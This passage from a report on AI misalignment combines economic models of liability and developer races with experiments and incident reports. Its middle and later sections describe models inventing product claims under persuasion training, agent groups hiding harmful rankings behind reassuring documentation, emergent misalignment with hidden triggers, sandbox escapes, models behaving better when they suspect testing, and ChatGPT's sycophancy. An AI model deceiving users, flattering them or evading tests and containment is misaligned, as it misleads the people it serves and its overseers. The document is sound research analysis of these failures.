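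For example, suppose a chatbot that ends conversations once it has answered the question earns its developer 30 million a year and is worth 90 million to society, including the profit. If it instead finds reasons to keep users talking, it earns 40 million but is worth only 50 million to society. A model trained perfectly to maximise profit will keep users talking, leaving society 40 million a year worse off than if it had ended the conversations.

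*Governing AI Agents* (2025) warns that a more obedient model could embolden people who want to use it for crime. A developer that cares only about the public good may still train a model that learns the wrong goal. Solving either the technical problem or the organisational one therefore leaves the other unsolved.

### What a contract leaves out

An ideal contract would specify the agent's reward for every action in every possible state of the world, but economists and legal scholars have recognised for decades that people can rarely write one. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that an AI system's reward function has gaps for much the same reasons, and that these gaps are routine and largely unavoidable.

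| Why a contract is incomplete | Why a reward function is incomplete |
|---|---|
| Nobody can think of every circumstance | Designers overlook side effects |
| Thinking and drafting are expensive | Designers decide not to spend more on engineering |
| A court could not observe or verify some of the terms | No known learning method can implement the reward |
| The parties plan to renegotiate when they know more | Designers plan to revise the reward later |

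A company that has skimped on engineering can fix this by spending more, but it cannot simply buy a learning method that nobody has invented. Finding a gap in a reward function is therefore not enough to tell whether managers or the limits of current science caused it.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow an example in which a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room, and one day a vase is in its path. The robot is rewarded only for moving boxes, so it knocks the vase over. A human worker whose contract mentioned only boxes would walk around the vase, because she might otherwise have to pay for it, lose her job or be unable to find another one, and she would feel ashamed. Her written contract is as incomplete as the robot's reward function, but it has support that the reward function lacks. Custom and law add terms to it, courts settle the unclear cases, and other people punish those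 who ignore the rules.

Telling the robot that vases are valuable would not be enough. If the boxes contain equipment that trauma patients urgently need, nobody will mind a broken vase unless it is sacred to the patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want AI systems to learn to predict which actions a community would condemn, and to count that condemnation against the action. They admit that fines and exclusion are difficult to apply to a machine, so they propose an artificial counterpart to guilt. Engineers would have to build this, but it could only work where a community has norms for the system to learn.

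Language models have since learned a great deal about human norms from their training text, and could explain why a worker should avoid the vase. Making sure that a model acts on this knowledge is harder. Norms also have gaps. For example, there is no settled custom about how hard an AI assistant may push a savings product.

Another result from contract economics is that when only some parts of a job are easy to measure, strongly rewarding those parts draws effort away from the rest. A garage that pays mechanics for each completed repair, for example, gives them a reason to recommend unnecessary ones. It may be better to pay mechanics a fixed salary or, similarly, to give an AI system a weaker reward for speed. By the same reasoning, a developer that gives managers bonuses for meeting launch dates should expect them to put less effort into safety, which is harder to measure.

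### Direct and social alignment

In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) use the principal-agent framework to distinguish direct alignment from social alignment. A directly aligned system pursues goals consistent with its operator's, regardless of how it affects anyone else. The two kinds of alignment differ because of externalities, which are effects on people who neither agreed to them nor were compensated.

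Direct alignment is similar to intent alignment but broader. It requires an operator to decide what she wants, convey it to the system, and make sure the system carries it out correctly. In one example, a man tells his phone to "call Jon" at 11 p.m., meaning his brother Jonathan, but the phone calls his boss and wakes him. In another, a developer removes race from the data for a tool that screens job applicants, but the tool infers race from names and addresses and still makes biased decisions.

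A third example appears in two versions. Mark builds a recommendation system to maximise the time people spend on a social network, and it increases political polarisation. In one version, this result dismays him. He had set too narrow a goal, and direct alignment has failed. In the other, he learns of the polarisation and carries on, and social alignment has failed. The software and its effects are the same in both, so nobody could tell the two failures apart by examining the system.

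The remedy depends on the operator's motives. If Mark is dismayed, he already has a reason to pay for better engineering, but if he doesn't care, someone else has to give him a reason to change the system. Korinek and Balwit suggest impact assessments, like those governments require before building a motorway, as well as pressure from staff and customers, bans, minimum standards, rights to sue, and taxes. They prefer taxes when society wants to reduce an activity but not eliminate it, as with some tracking of individuals. A socially aligned system can still have externalities. For example, most societies allow a company to take customers from its competitors by building a better product.

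They also recommend rules that apply directly to AI systems. One lending algorithm is easier to test for bias than hundreds of loan officers, so a rule for the algorithm could restrain a dishonest lender and help an inexperienced one. But a system can't pay a fine, so regulators would still have to enforce the rule against the organisation that runs it.

Society's preferences are also difficult to determine. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that, under some reasonable-looking conditions, no method except dictatorship can always combine individual rankings into a consistent ranking for society. Korinek and Balwit therefore ask only that systems respect choices on which people broadly agree, such as saving lives. At the bank, most people would agree that an assistant should not recommend a fund that charges 2 per cent to someone who asked for a cheap one. They might disagree about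 whether it may mention the bank's own products first, and social alignment would not resolve that disagreement.

### Paying for another week of testing

An example shows how a firm's share of the harm affects its decisions. A firm is about to release a model that has a 10% chance of causing harm worth 100 million. Each week of testing, including the repairs that follow, halves the chance. If the harm occurs, the firm will bear 20 million of it and other people will bear the rest. After *t* weeks at a weekly cost *k*, the firm expects to pay *kt* + 20 × 0.1 × 0.5ᵗ, while the expected total cost to society is *kt* + 100 × 0.1 × 0.5ᵗ. The table gives these amounts in millions, with the lowest in each column in bold.

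| Weeks | Chance of harm | Firm's cost at 2 a week | Society's cost at 2 a week | Firm's cost at 0.8 a week | Society's cost at 0.8 a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | **2.00** | 10.00 | 2.00 | 10.00 |
| 1 | 5% | 3.00 | 7.00 | **1.80** | 5.80 |
| 2 | 2.5% | 4.50 | **6.50** | 2.10 | 4.10 |
| 3 | 1.25% | 6.25 | 7.25 | 2.65 | **3.65** |
| 4 | 0.625% | 8.13 | 8.63 | 3.33 | 3.83 |

If testing costs 2 million a week, the firm does not test at all, because the first week would reduce its expected losses by only 1 million. Two weeks of testing would be best for society. The cost of testing is part of the alignment tax, and here the firm pays none of it. If better methods reduce the cost to 0.8 million a week, the firm tests for one week, but three weeks would now be best for society. Cheaper testing makes more weeks worthwhile for both the firm and society, so the gap between them is still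 two weeks.

If the law makes the firm pay for all the harm, its costs become the same as society's and the gap closes at either price of testing. But the engineers' work in making testing cheaper also helps a lot. On its own, it reduces the total cost to society from 10 million to 5.8 million, while full liability alone reduces it to 6.5 million. Together they reduce it to 3.65 million. The benefit of cheaper testing depends heavily on the numbers. If the engineers had only brought the price down to 1.2 million a week, the firm would still not have tested, and their work would have made no difference.

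Full liability also fails if the firm cannot pay. A firm with assets of 20 million loses the same amount whether the bill is 20 million or 100 million. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports strong evidence of this effect from environmental cases and explains how compulsory insurance could correct it. In the example, a fair premium would be 10 million without testing, 5 million after one week and 2.5 million after two, so the firm would test for two weeks at the original price of testing. However, the insurer could only lower the premium for testing if it could judge the tests. The law has to make insurance compulsory because a judgment-proof firm has no reason to insure against damages it could not pay.

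Full liability is not always the best policy either. *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) models AI that can be used for attack or defence, where a developer may give some users access before potential attackers. If this early period is long enough, full liability is best in the paper's main case. But delaying wider access has drawbacks, which can justify a shorter period and only partial liability.

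When a firm builds a product on another company's model, either company could pay for safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider and several competing customers, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give bad legal advice. The agencies bear the damage to their reputations, but the provider still has some reason to make the model safer because it can then charge more for access. The provider may invest too little, since it does not receive the full value of the improvement. Competition, however, generally leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profits.

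In this model, a legal minimum level of safety increases investment, but a strict minimum reduces profits and might drive the provider out of the market. Tsoy considers only everyday errors that more training data can reduce, not catastrophes. The travel agencies in his model also lose business when their chatbots make mistakes, whereas the bank would risk losing less business if customers never noticed they had bought an expensive fund.

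### Races between developers

The firm in the testing example has no competitors. Suppose instead that testing costs 0.8 million a week and each week of delay also shifts 0.5 million in profit from the firm to a rival. Delay then costs the firm 1.3 million a week, so the firm goes back to doing no testing. The cost to society is still 0.8 million a week, because the rival gains what the firm loses. Even with full liability, the firm would test for two weeks instead of three.

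*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models an extreme form of this competition, in which *n* teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

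When teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that reduces its safety by a small amount *ε* raises this chance by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *se*. The reduction also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster if the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting precautions when the gain *εse*/*μ* equals the loss *ε*/*n*, so they choose *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or complete safety if this is more than 1. More rivals or more enmity reduce safety. A larger *μ* increases it, because skill then matters more than haste.

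Armstrong and his co-authors derive similar formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. For *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge is dangerous here because a team that knows it is weak cuts its precautions to catch up, and a leader does the same when it can see a rival close behind. But when enmity is low and skill matters little, it can be safer for everyone's capability to be public than for each team to know only its own. Extra teams can also reduce the danger if each knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. At *μ* = 10 and *e* = 1, the risk falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five, because only weak teams take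 risks and a weak team is less likely to win against four others.

These teams make one choice and cannot react to each other. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a different conclusion about information in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where two firms can adjust their speed continuously. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate *g*, between 0 and the firms' maximum speed of 1. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster may end both firms' profits. A firm's profits grow at rate *α* with its own capability and shrink at rate *β* with its rival's.

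The result depends on the effective hazard, a measure of how dangerous it is to race. Mutual restraint can last if the hazard is at least (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), and a permanent race can last if it is no more than (1 − *g*)*α*. With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, both are possible when the hazard is between 0.5 and 1. Both firms would then be better off if they held back together, but neither can bring this about just by slowing down. Faster progress in safety makes restraint easier to sustain, but racing remains possible even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can advance.

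In Fudenberg and Koh's model, secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm that can hide a new model until it is deployed can build up a lead before its rival responds. In the intermediate range, restraint may then last only if firms deploy their models quickly enough. This matters for the limits on AI capability that leading developers proposed in 2026, because a company is unlikely to keep to a limit if it can't tell whether others are doing so. Knowing a rival's strength may still tempt a team to take risks, as in the earlier result, but a firm needs to know what its rival is doing to respond to cheating.

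Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure how much of a race comes from firms ignoring harm to others and how much from the wish to win. Each of *N* labs decides how much computing power to use to make its models more capable. Faster research brings the lab's reward sooner and improves its chance of winning a commercial prize, but adds to the risk of a catastrophe that would ruin every lab. If the labs decided together, they would accept a month's delay whenever it reduced the cumulative hazard by at least *r*, the monthly discount rate, which Gan sets at 0.25%. A lab deciding alone would accept the delay only if the reduction were at least *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*. The first term is larger than *r* because the lab counts only its own share of the hazard. The second term reflects competition for the prize, where *κ* measures how much a head start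 helps and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three labs, the required reduction is 8.3%, of which competition for the prize accounts for 7.5 percentage points.

In the model, racing labs complete the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule, they would take 69 months, and the chance would be 6%. If each lab had to account for all the hazard its research adds, roughly as under full liability, but still competed for the prize, the chance would be 33%. If speed did not affect who wins the prize, it would be 12%. A single lab that slows to the pace of the common rule achieves only 27% of what the rule would, because its rivals slow down much less.

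The model also supports the point about cheaper testing. When safety research becomes 25% more productive, the risk falls from 75% to 66%. It would fall to 63% if the labs kept their old pace, but they respond by racing faster. Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which six AI and chip companies agreed to safety audits in September 2026. The accord does not restrict speed, so in the model the audits can reduce the risk but not slow the race.

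Gan's figures are illustrations, not forecasts. The 75% risk from racing comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the value of *κ* that makes racing labs spend half their computing power on research. He acknowledges that the contest's large role in a lab's decision therefore follows mostly from these assumptions. If the risk from racing is 25% instead, the contest's average share of the difference between racing and a common rule falls from 65% to 44%.

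### When safety cannot be bought

All of these models assume that developers have some way to become safer. Armstrong's teams can always choose complete safety if they accept a slower pace, Tsoy's companies can buy more training data, and Fudenberg and Koh's firms can wait for safety knowledge to catch up. But the learning problems that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe are unsolved, so a method may not exist.

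Suppose the tests in the example find nothing useful, so the chance of harm stays at 10% however long they last. Even under full liability, the firm will not test, since each week of testing costs money and prevents no harm. It will release the model if it expects to earn more than the 10 million it expects to pay in damages. A higher penalty might protect the public by persuading the firm to cancel the release, but no penalty could make the model safe. In Gan's model, labs can choose how fast to go but cannot give up the project. If they learn nothing from safety research, even a common rule does not slow them down, because delay would only prolong their exposure to danger.

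Incentives can encourage a company to pay for research into new methods, but they cannot guarantee that the research will succeed. They also work badly if the company misjudges the risk. Even under full liability, a company that believes the chance of harm is 1% when it is really 10% expects a week of testing to save only 0.5 million, so it will not spend 2 million on it. The models also treat each company as a single decision-maker, but a fine that the company may have to pay in five years will have little effect on a manager who expects to have left by then.

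## Controlled experiments on models, incentives and organisations

Controlled experiments can test whether real systems and people behave as economic models predict, which the models alone can't show. Researchers change one factor, keep everything else as constant as they can, and compare the results. If behaviour changes, they have good evidence that the factor caused the change under those conditions. Researchers have varied what a model's training rewards, how AI agents divide a task, what the training data contain, and whether an AI's advice matches company policy.

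### Training for sales, votes and attention

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested whether training a language model to win over an audience also makes it less honest. The title refers to an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander that uses the biblical god Moloch as a symbol of destructive competition. El and Zou trained two small models whose weights anyone can download, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Each model wrote sales pitches for electronic goods, campaign statements for congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. They used 1,024 real product descriptions, biographies or articles to train the models for each task, and another 1,024 to test them. They instructed the models to be persuasive but faithful to the source.

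During training, the model wrote two versions of a message and 20 simulated people chose between them. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini simulated each person using a different biography. El and Zou then trained the message-writing model further on the version that most of the audience preferred. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

Nobody rewarded the models for lying, but most kinds of misbehaviour became more common. The table gives the percentage of messages that had each problem before and after training with text feedback. Another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, judged the messages.

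| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Populist language in campaign statements | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Unsupported figures in campaign statements | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Unsupported figures in social media posts | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |
| Encouragement of unsafe acts in social media posts | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

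In one example, the original model's pitch for a watch case made no claim about the material. After training with text feedback, the model said the case was made of soft, flexible silicone, which the product description did not mention.

The training also made the messages more persuasive. Simulated customers chose the trained Llama model's pitches over the original model's about 56% of the time, and real people did so at almost the same rate, in 520 of 925 choices. The match is good evidence that the simulated customers were realistic enough for the sales task, but it doesn't show that people preferred the pitches because of the false claims.

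El and Zou's most striking figures are relative increases. The 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media is a rise from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's posts. Their summary also pairs a 4.9% gain in votes, which came from Llama, with a 22.3% rise in election disinformation, which came from Qwen. Under the same training method, Qwen's gain in votes was 2.4 percentage points.

The results also depend on the audience. The audience biographies in the main experiment include one for Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. When El and Zou replaced the biographies with basic facts such as age, education and income, misrepresentation in sales still rose by an average of 18% and populist language by 19%. But unsupported figures in campaign statements did not increase on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly.

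Some of the measures are crude. A message counts as disinformation if it contains a figure that is not in the source. This test would flag true figures from elsewhere and miss lies that contain no numbers. Populist language is also a debatable sign of misalignment, since a candidate may want it.

El and Zou compared the trained models with the originals, but not with models trained on randomly chosen messages. That comparison would have shown how much of the change came from the audience's preferences and how much from additional training of any kind. The two competing messages also came from the same model. A monopolist with sales targets could train its model in the same way, so the experiment does not test whether rivalry between companies makes them less careful.

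El and Zou's experiment is still relevant to the bank with the savings assistant. If the bank retrained the assistant on recommendations that customers had accepted, the assistant might learn to misdescribe funds even though no manager had asked for this. The sales target and the learning process would both be causes. The developer might be able to prevent it, because companies often train models through the developer's own service. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o mini on the election task, OpenAI's system rejected the job as unsafe. They met no comparable restriction on training for sales or social media.

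### One agent or several

Companies increasingly divide tasks among several AI agents. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "AI organisation" for agents that have different roles, communicate, and work towards a common goal. The experiment is not direct evidence about human companies because these organisations consist entirely of software. The agents have no salaries, careers or legal duties, and they cannot resign or contact journalists.

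Shen and colleagues compared such groups with single agents that ran the same model, mainly Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. They used 12 tasks in which the more profitable solution tends to be less ethical. Ten of the tasks asked for a consultant's proposal, and each of these was inspired by a case in which a US federal agency acted against misconduct. In one, a fictional bank wants to increase its lending profits by 25% and has noticed that it earns most from poorer and minority customers who keep refinancing their loans. This task was inspired by the case of Countrywide Financial, a lender that paid $335 million to settle allegations of discrimination.

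The groups contained managers, specialists and interns, who emailed each other until one agent wrote the proposal. Shen and colleagues gave the single agent a list of the same roles and told it to simulate a discussion between them, so that role-playing alone would not explain any difference. They ran each proposal task 15 times and had AI models grade the proposals from 1 to 7 for business value and for ethics, using criteria adapted from Claude's constitution.

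In an example from the lending task, the single agent refused to help the bank exploit vulnerable people and proposed products that would improve customers' finances. It scored 7 for ethics and 2 for business. A group of agents suggested targeting areas where households earned less than $45,000 and keeping records that would help the bank defend the plan to regulators. It scored 2.5 for ethics and 5.5 for business.

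A refusal earns full marks for ethics, so the single agents might have scored better only because they refused more often. Over the ten proposal tasks, they scored 2.92 points higher than the groups for ethics, and still 2.27 points higher when Shen and colleagues removed all the refusals. Shen and colleagues also asked people to rate 74 proposals, without telling them which system had written each one. On a scale from 0 to 1, the single agents averaged 0.72 and the groups 0.38. Only one person rated each proposal, so we don't know how much raters would have agreed.

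The business scores are less convincing. The grading instructions penalised any proposal that replaced the client's problem with a more "ethical problem", and graders had to estimate how much value the proposal would create within three months. A discrimination lawsuit would take longer than that, so a prudent executive might have thought the lending plan terrible business. The instructions therefore built part of the conflict between profit and ethics into the measure.

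The two software tasks avoid this difficulty because Shen and colleagues could run the finished programs and measure the programs' behaviour. In one, agents built a system that recommends news articles, some of them false, and the false articles tended to attract more views. In the other, they built a system that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treatment costs eight times as much as discharge. Across 50 runs of each task, the groups again did better on the business goal and worse on ethics, recommending more false articles and missing more cases of sepsis.

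Transcripts suggest two explanations. The managing agent split the work into narrow parts, and ethical limits it left out of an assignment tended to disappear. Warnings also failed to spread. In the consultancy, when agents raised ethical concerns, the others did not respond and then stopped including those agents in emails. On the software team, reviewers often ran the existing tests and approved a colleague's work without checking whether it conflicted with their own.

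In one run of the news task, an agent wrote documentation that promised to minimise misinformation, while another wrote code that ranked articles higher if they seemed likely to be false. False articles made up 88% of the group's top 50 recommendations and 20% of the single agent's, both above the client's limit of 5%. The group may have misunderstood what a score meant. Its agents could still have been aligned on Christiano's definition, because they may have been trying to do what the client wanted. The group was misaligned under Jha and colleagues' ideal of task reliability, whatever the reason for the failure.

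Shen and colleagues then varied the organisation, creating 90 consultancies of 3 to 16 agents with hierarchical, centralised, flat or random structures. Size and structure had little effect, and it mattered more how many of the agents were told to ignore ethics. The same may not be true of human staff.

The gap between groups and single agents depended heavily on the model. When Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the gap nearly disappeared in two of the three settings. The table shows how much higher or lower the groups scored than single agents, on a scale from 0 to 1.

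| Setting | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.550 | −0.483 | +0.062 | −0.045 |
| News recommendations | +0.087 | −0.142 | +0.098 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.163 | −0.154 | +0.013 | −0.007 |

For the news task, Opus 4.5 made single agents and groups more ethical by the same amount, so the gap between them remained. In the consultancy, there was a considerable alignment tax, as groups running Opus 4.5 scored 0.504 higher for ethics than groups running Opus 4.1 but 0.575 lower for business. A company that looked only at the business score would therefore have had reason to keep Opus 4.1.

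The result does not hold for every developer's models. Groups and single agents running OpenAI's GPT-4.1 both scored poorly for ethics, and neither generally did better than the other. Agents running GPT-5 mini often failed to send emails in the right format, so groups of them worked badly. Shen and colleagues claim only that, in some realistic cases, a model follows its developer's rules when working alone but not in a group. That is enough to support Großmann's point that testing the parts of a system cannot replace testing the whole system.

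### Narrow training without a market

The models in El and Zou's experiment had to appeal to customers, voters or readers. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) produced more dramatic misbehaviour without any audience. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they trained the existing model further on a smaller set of examples. In each of the 6,000 examples, a user asked for help with programming and an assistant supplied code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw.

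As expected, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. But it also began to give harmful advice and express hostility to humans in conversations unrelated to programming. On selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The figure for the more capable GPT-4.1 was about 50%, while weaker models hardly showed the effect. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment.

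Their control conditions help to identify the cause. Models trained in a similar way on secure code did not become broadly misaligned, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class about security. So neither further training nor the flawed code was enough to produce the effect. Betley and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the intention the examples seem to imply. An assistant that secretly gives a trusting user dangerous code looks malicious, and the model may learn to act like that kind of assistant in general.

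Betley and colleagues measured an open-weight model every ten training steps and found no sign that a developer could stop training after the model had learned the narrow task but before its general behaviour deteriorated. They also found that base models can develop the same problem, so it does not depend on a particular company's post-training.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports the effect in a Llama model with 70 billion weights that was trained on examples of risky financial advice. The model's rate of misaligned answers rose from zero to 40.7%. The researchers then tried a purely technical remedy, shifting the model's internal activity in a direction associated with honesty while it was running. This partly reversed the effect, reducing the rate to between 20.8% and 24.2%.

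The bank could run into this problem if it fine-tuned its assistant on the records of salespeople who had misled customers, but it is not clear how likely that is. In most of these experiments, AI models wrote at least part of the training data, and the researchers made the examples bad on purpose. Betley and colleagues cite a study that used incorrect material written by people and also found broad misalignment. However, the misalignment was closely connected with incoherent answers, which a bank would probably notice.

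Ordinary tests might also miss the problem. Betley and colleagues trained models that misbehaved only when the user's message contained a particular trigger, such as a certain word. They also found more misalignment when they asked for answers in a format resembling the training examples. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that some test questions reveal much more misalignment than others. They found that a model's internal activity on a question before the narrow training helps predict how badly it will answer afterwards. Testers might be able to use this to choose better questions.

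Emergent misalignment is strong evidence against the view that failures come only from bad incentives, because nothing in the training rewarded sales, votes or attention. Managers still influence the choice of data and tests, but a careful manager in 2024 would have had little reason to expect that training a model on flawed code could make it give bad advice about everyday life.

### Two versions of the same product

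Companies constantly change their models, and the results can look like those of an experiment. Developers can test a model in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to limit what software can reach. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped from sandboxes less often in Anthropic's controlled tests.

This improvement is not evidence for any particular cause, because Anthropic changed many things at once. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists improvements in coding, reasoning and vision, among other changes. Managers also had a reason to pay attention. In the *System Card* (2026) for the previous version, Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", because recent incidents during cybersecurity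 tests had made it less certain. Engineers may have found a better training method, managers may have given the problem a higher priority, or both.

The improvement may also be smaller than it looks, because a model may behave well when it suspects it is being tested. In an experiment cited by Großmann, Deckenbach and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on texts describing evaluation procedures. The models then refused harmful prompts more often on safety benchmarks, which suggests that awareness of testing can make a model look safer than it is. The experiment doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 behaved better for this reason, but a fall in escapes during tests can't rule it out.

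### When an AI contradicts company policy

Information systems researchers run experiments on people. Ghasemaghaei gave 349 employees a hiring scenario in which a company had a stated policy and an AI system recommended a candidate. She compared reactions to recommendations that followed the policy with reactions to those that contradicted it.

Employees who saw a contradiction were more likely to feel that the company had broken its side of the psychological contract, the unwritten understanding of what employer and employee owe each other. This feeling reduced their trust in the AI's integrity and made them less willing to follow its recommendation. The reaction was stronger among employees who found the AI easier to understand. It was also stronger when the policy the AI broke was a promise about values. Ghasemaghaei found this last result in an additional analysis after the main study,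 so it needs confirmation.

The experiment shows what happens after an AI departs from policy, but not why it would do so, because the researcher created the contradiction. It also bears on who can limit the damage. An employee who notices the contradiction and rejects the recommendation protects the candidate, even if nobody repairs the AI. The bank's customer has less protection, because if she has never read the bank's promise to recommend the cheapest suitable fund, she won't notice that the assistant has broken it.

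Employees may also have their own reasons to reject an AI's advice. *Partner or Rival?* (Ansari and Ghasemaghaei, 2026) found in an experiment with 432 employees that stronger conflict between the AI's recommendation and a person's own judgement increased cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding incompatible beliefs. A company that relies on staff to catch the AI's mistakes has to consider that they may also resist it when it is right.

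In four randomised experiments, Saffarizadeh and colleagues found that people's trust in an AI's creator carried over to the AI more strongly when the creator could steer the system, and less strongly when users could steer it themselves or when it acted more autonomously. This makes sense, since the creator's character matters more when the creator is in charge, but it leaves customers exposed because the creator can also steer the system against them. A customer who trusts her bank and knows that it controls the assistant may be especially willing to buy a fund that the bank has told the assistant to promote.

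Saffarizadeh and colleagues conclude that developers should consider whose goals an AI is aligned with and stop using one approach for everybody. Their experiments support the first recommendation better than the second, because they measured trust and not whether people were better off.

None of these experiments randomly assigned management practices to companies, which would test the organisational framing most directly. On a small scale, a bank with 40 product teams could choose 20 at random and require their managers to show test results to the directors before a launch. After a year, it could compare how many known faults each half had released. The bank would have to count faults the same way in both halves, because managers who must report test results may be tempted to test less.

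### From a possible cause to a share of failures

An experiment can show that a factor can cause misbehaviour, but not how many real failures it causes, because that also depends on how common the factor is. Suppose that 1% of AI products normally develop a serious fault, and that training on sales doubles this to 2%. If 100 out of 1,000 products have had such training, we would expect 11 faulty products, and the training would account for one of them, or 9%. If 900 have had it, the experimental result would be the same, but we would expect 19 faulty products, and the training would account for nine, or 47%.

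The researchers also exaggerated some conditions on purpose. Shen and colleagues chose tasks in which profit conflicts with ethics, and Betley and colleagues trained their models on deliberately bad examples. These are sensible ways to find a problem, but the resulting percentages don't estimate how often ordinary users will encounter it. We also can't rank the causes by comparing the 20% rate of misaligned answers after training on insecure code with Qwen's 1.3% rate of misleading sales pitches, because the researchers counted different things.

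Even knowing exactly how common each factor is would not always show how to divide the blame between technology and organisation. In Shen and colleagues' consultancy, replacing a group of Opus 4.1 agents with a single Opus 4.1 agent raised the ethics score by 0.483. Keeping the group but switching to Opus 4.5 raised it by 0.504. The low score required both the group and Opus 4.1, so either change would have removed the whole gap, and it would be correct to attribute all of the gap either to the way the agents were organised or to the model.

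## Case reports of failures in deployed systems

A report on a real failure can establish who knew what, who made the decisions, and when, but it cannot isolate a cause as an experiment can, because nobody held the other factors constant. Four incidents from 2025 and 2026 left enough of a record to establish these facts. Three involved chatbots that the public was using. The fourth began in a company's internal tests, but the AI agents in those tests broke into another company's live systems.

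### A flattering update to ChatGPT

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse, behaviour that researchers call sycophancy. When a user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential.

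OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update probably made ChatGPT more sycophantic. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores the model's answers on several reward signals, such as whether they are correct, safe and in line with the Model Spec, and the weight of each signal affects the model's behaviour. For this update, engineers added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, who sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. This signal and the other changes in the update had each looked beneficial when engineers tested them separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

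The update did well on OpenAI's prepared test questions and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users try a new version and the company compares their reactions with those of other users. None of the tests required before a launch measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec discourages it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had liked it, and a week later said this was "the wrong call".

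The warning may have been more specific than OpenAI's account suggests. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too eager to prolong conversations and validate the user, and set up a channel on the company's messaging system to discuss its sycophancy. OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy. The difference matters because managers are easier to excuse for overruling a vague feeling than a correct diagnosis. Four employees also told the newspaper that people in the A/B test were more likely to return to this version daily, at a time when the rate of return had become an important measure for the product team.

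By the Sunday after the April update's release, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday. OpenAI described the earlier version as more balanced, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was sycophantic too. The company did not go back further because it would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding, a kind of loss known as an alignment tax. The newspaper also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. The April update was in use for only a few days, so the decision to release it cannot explain most of them.

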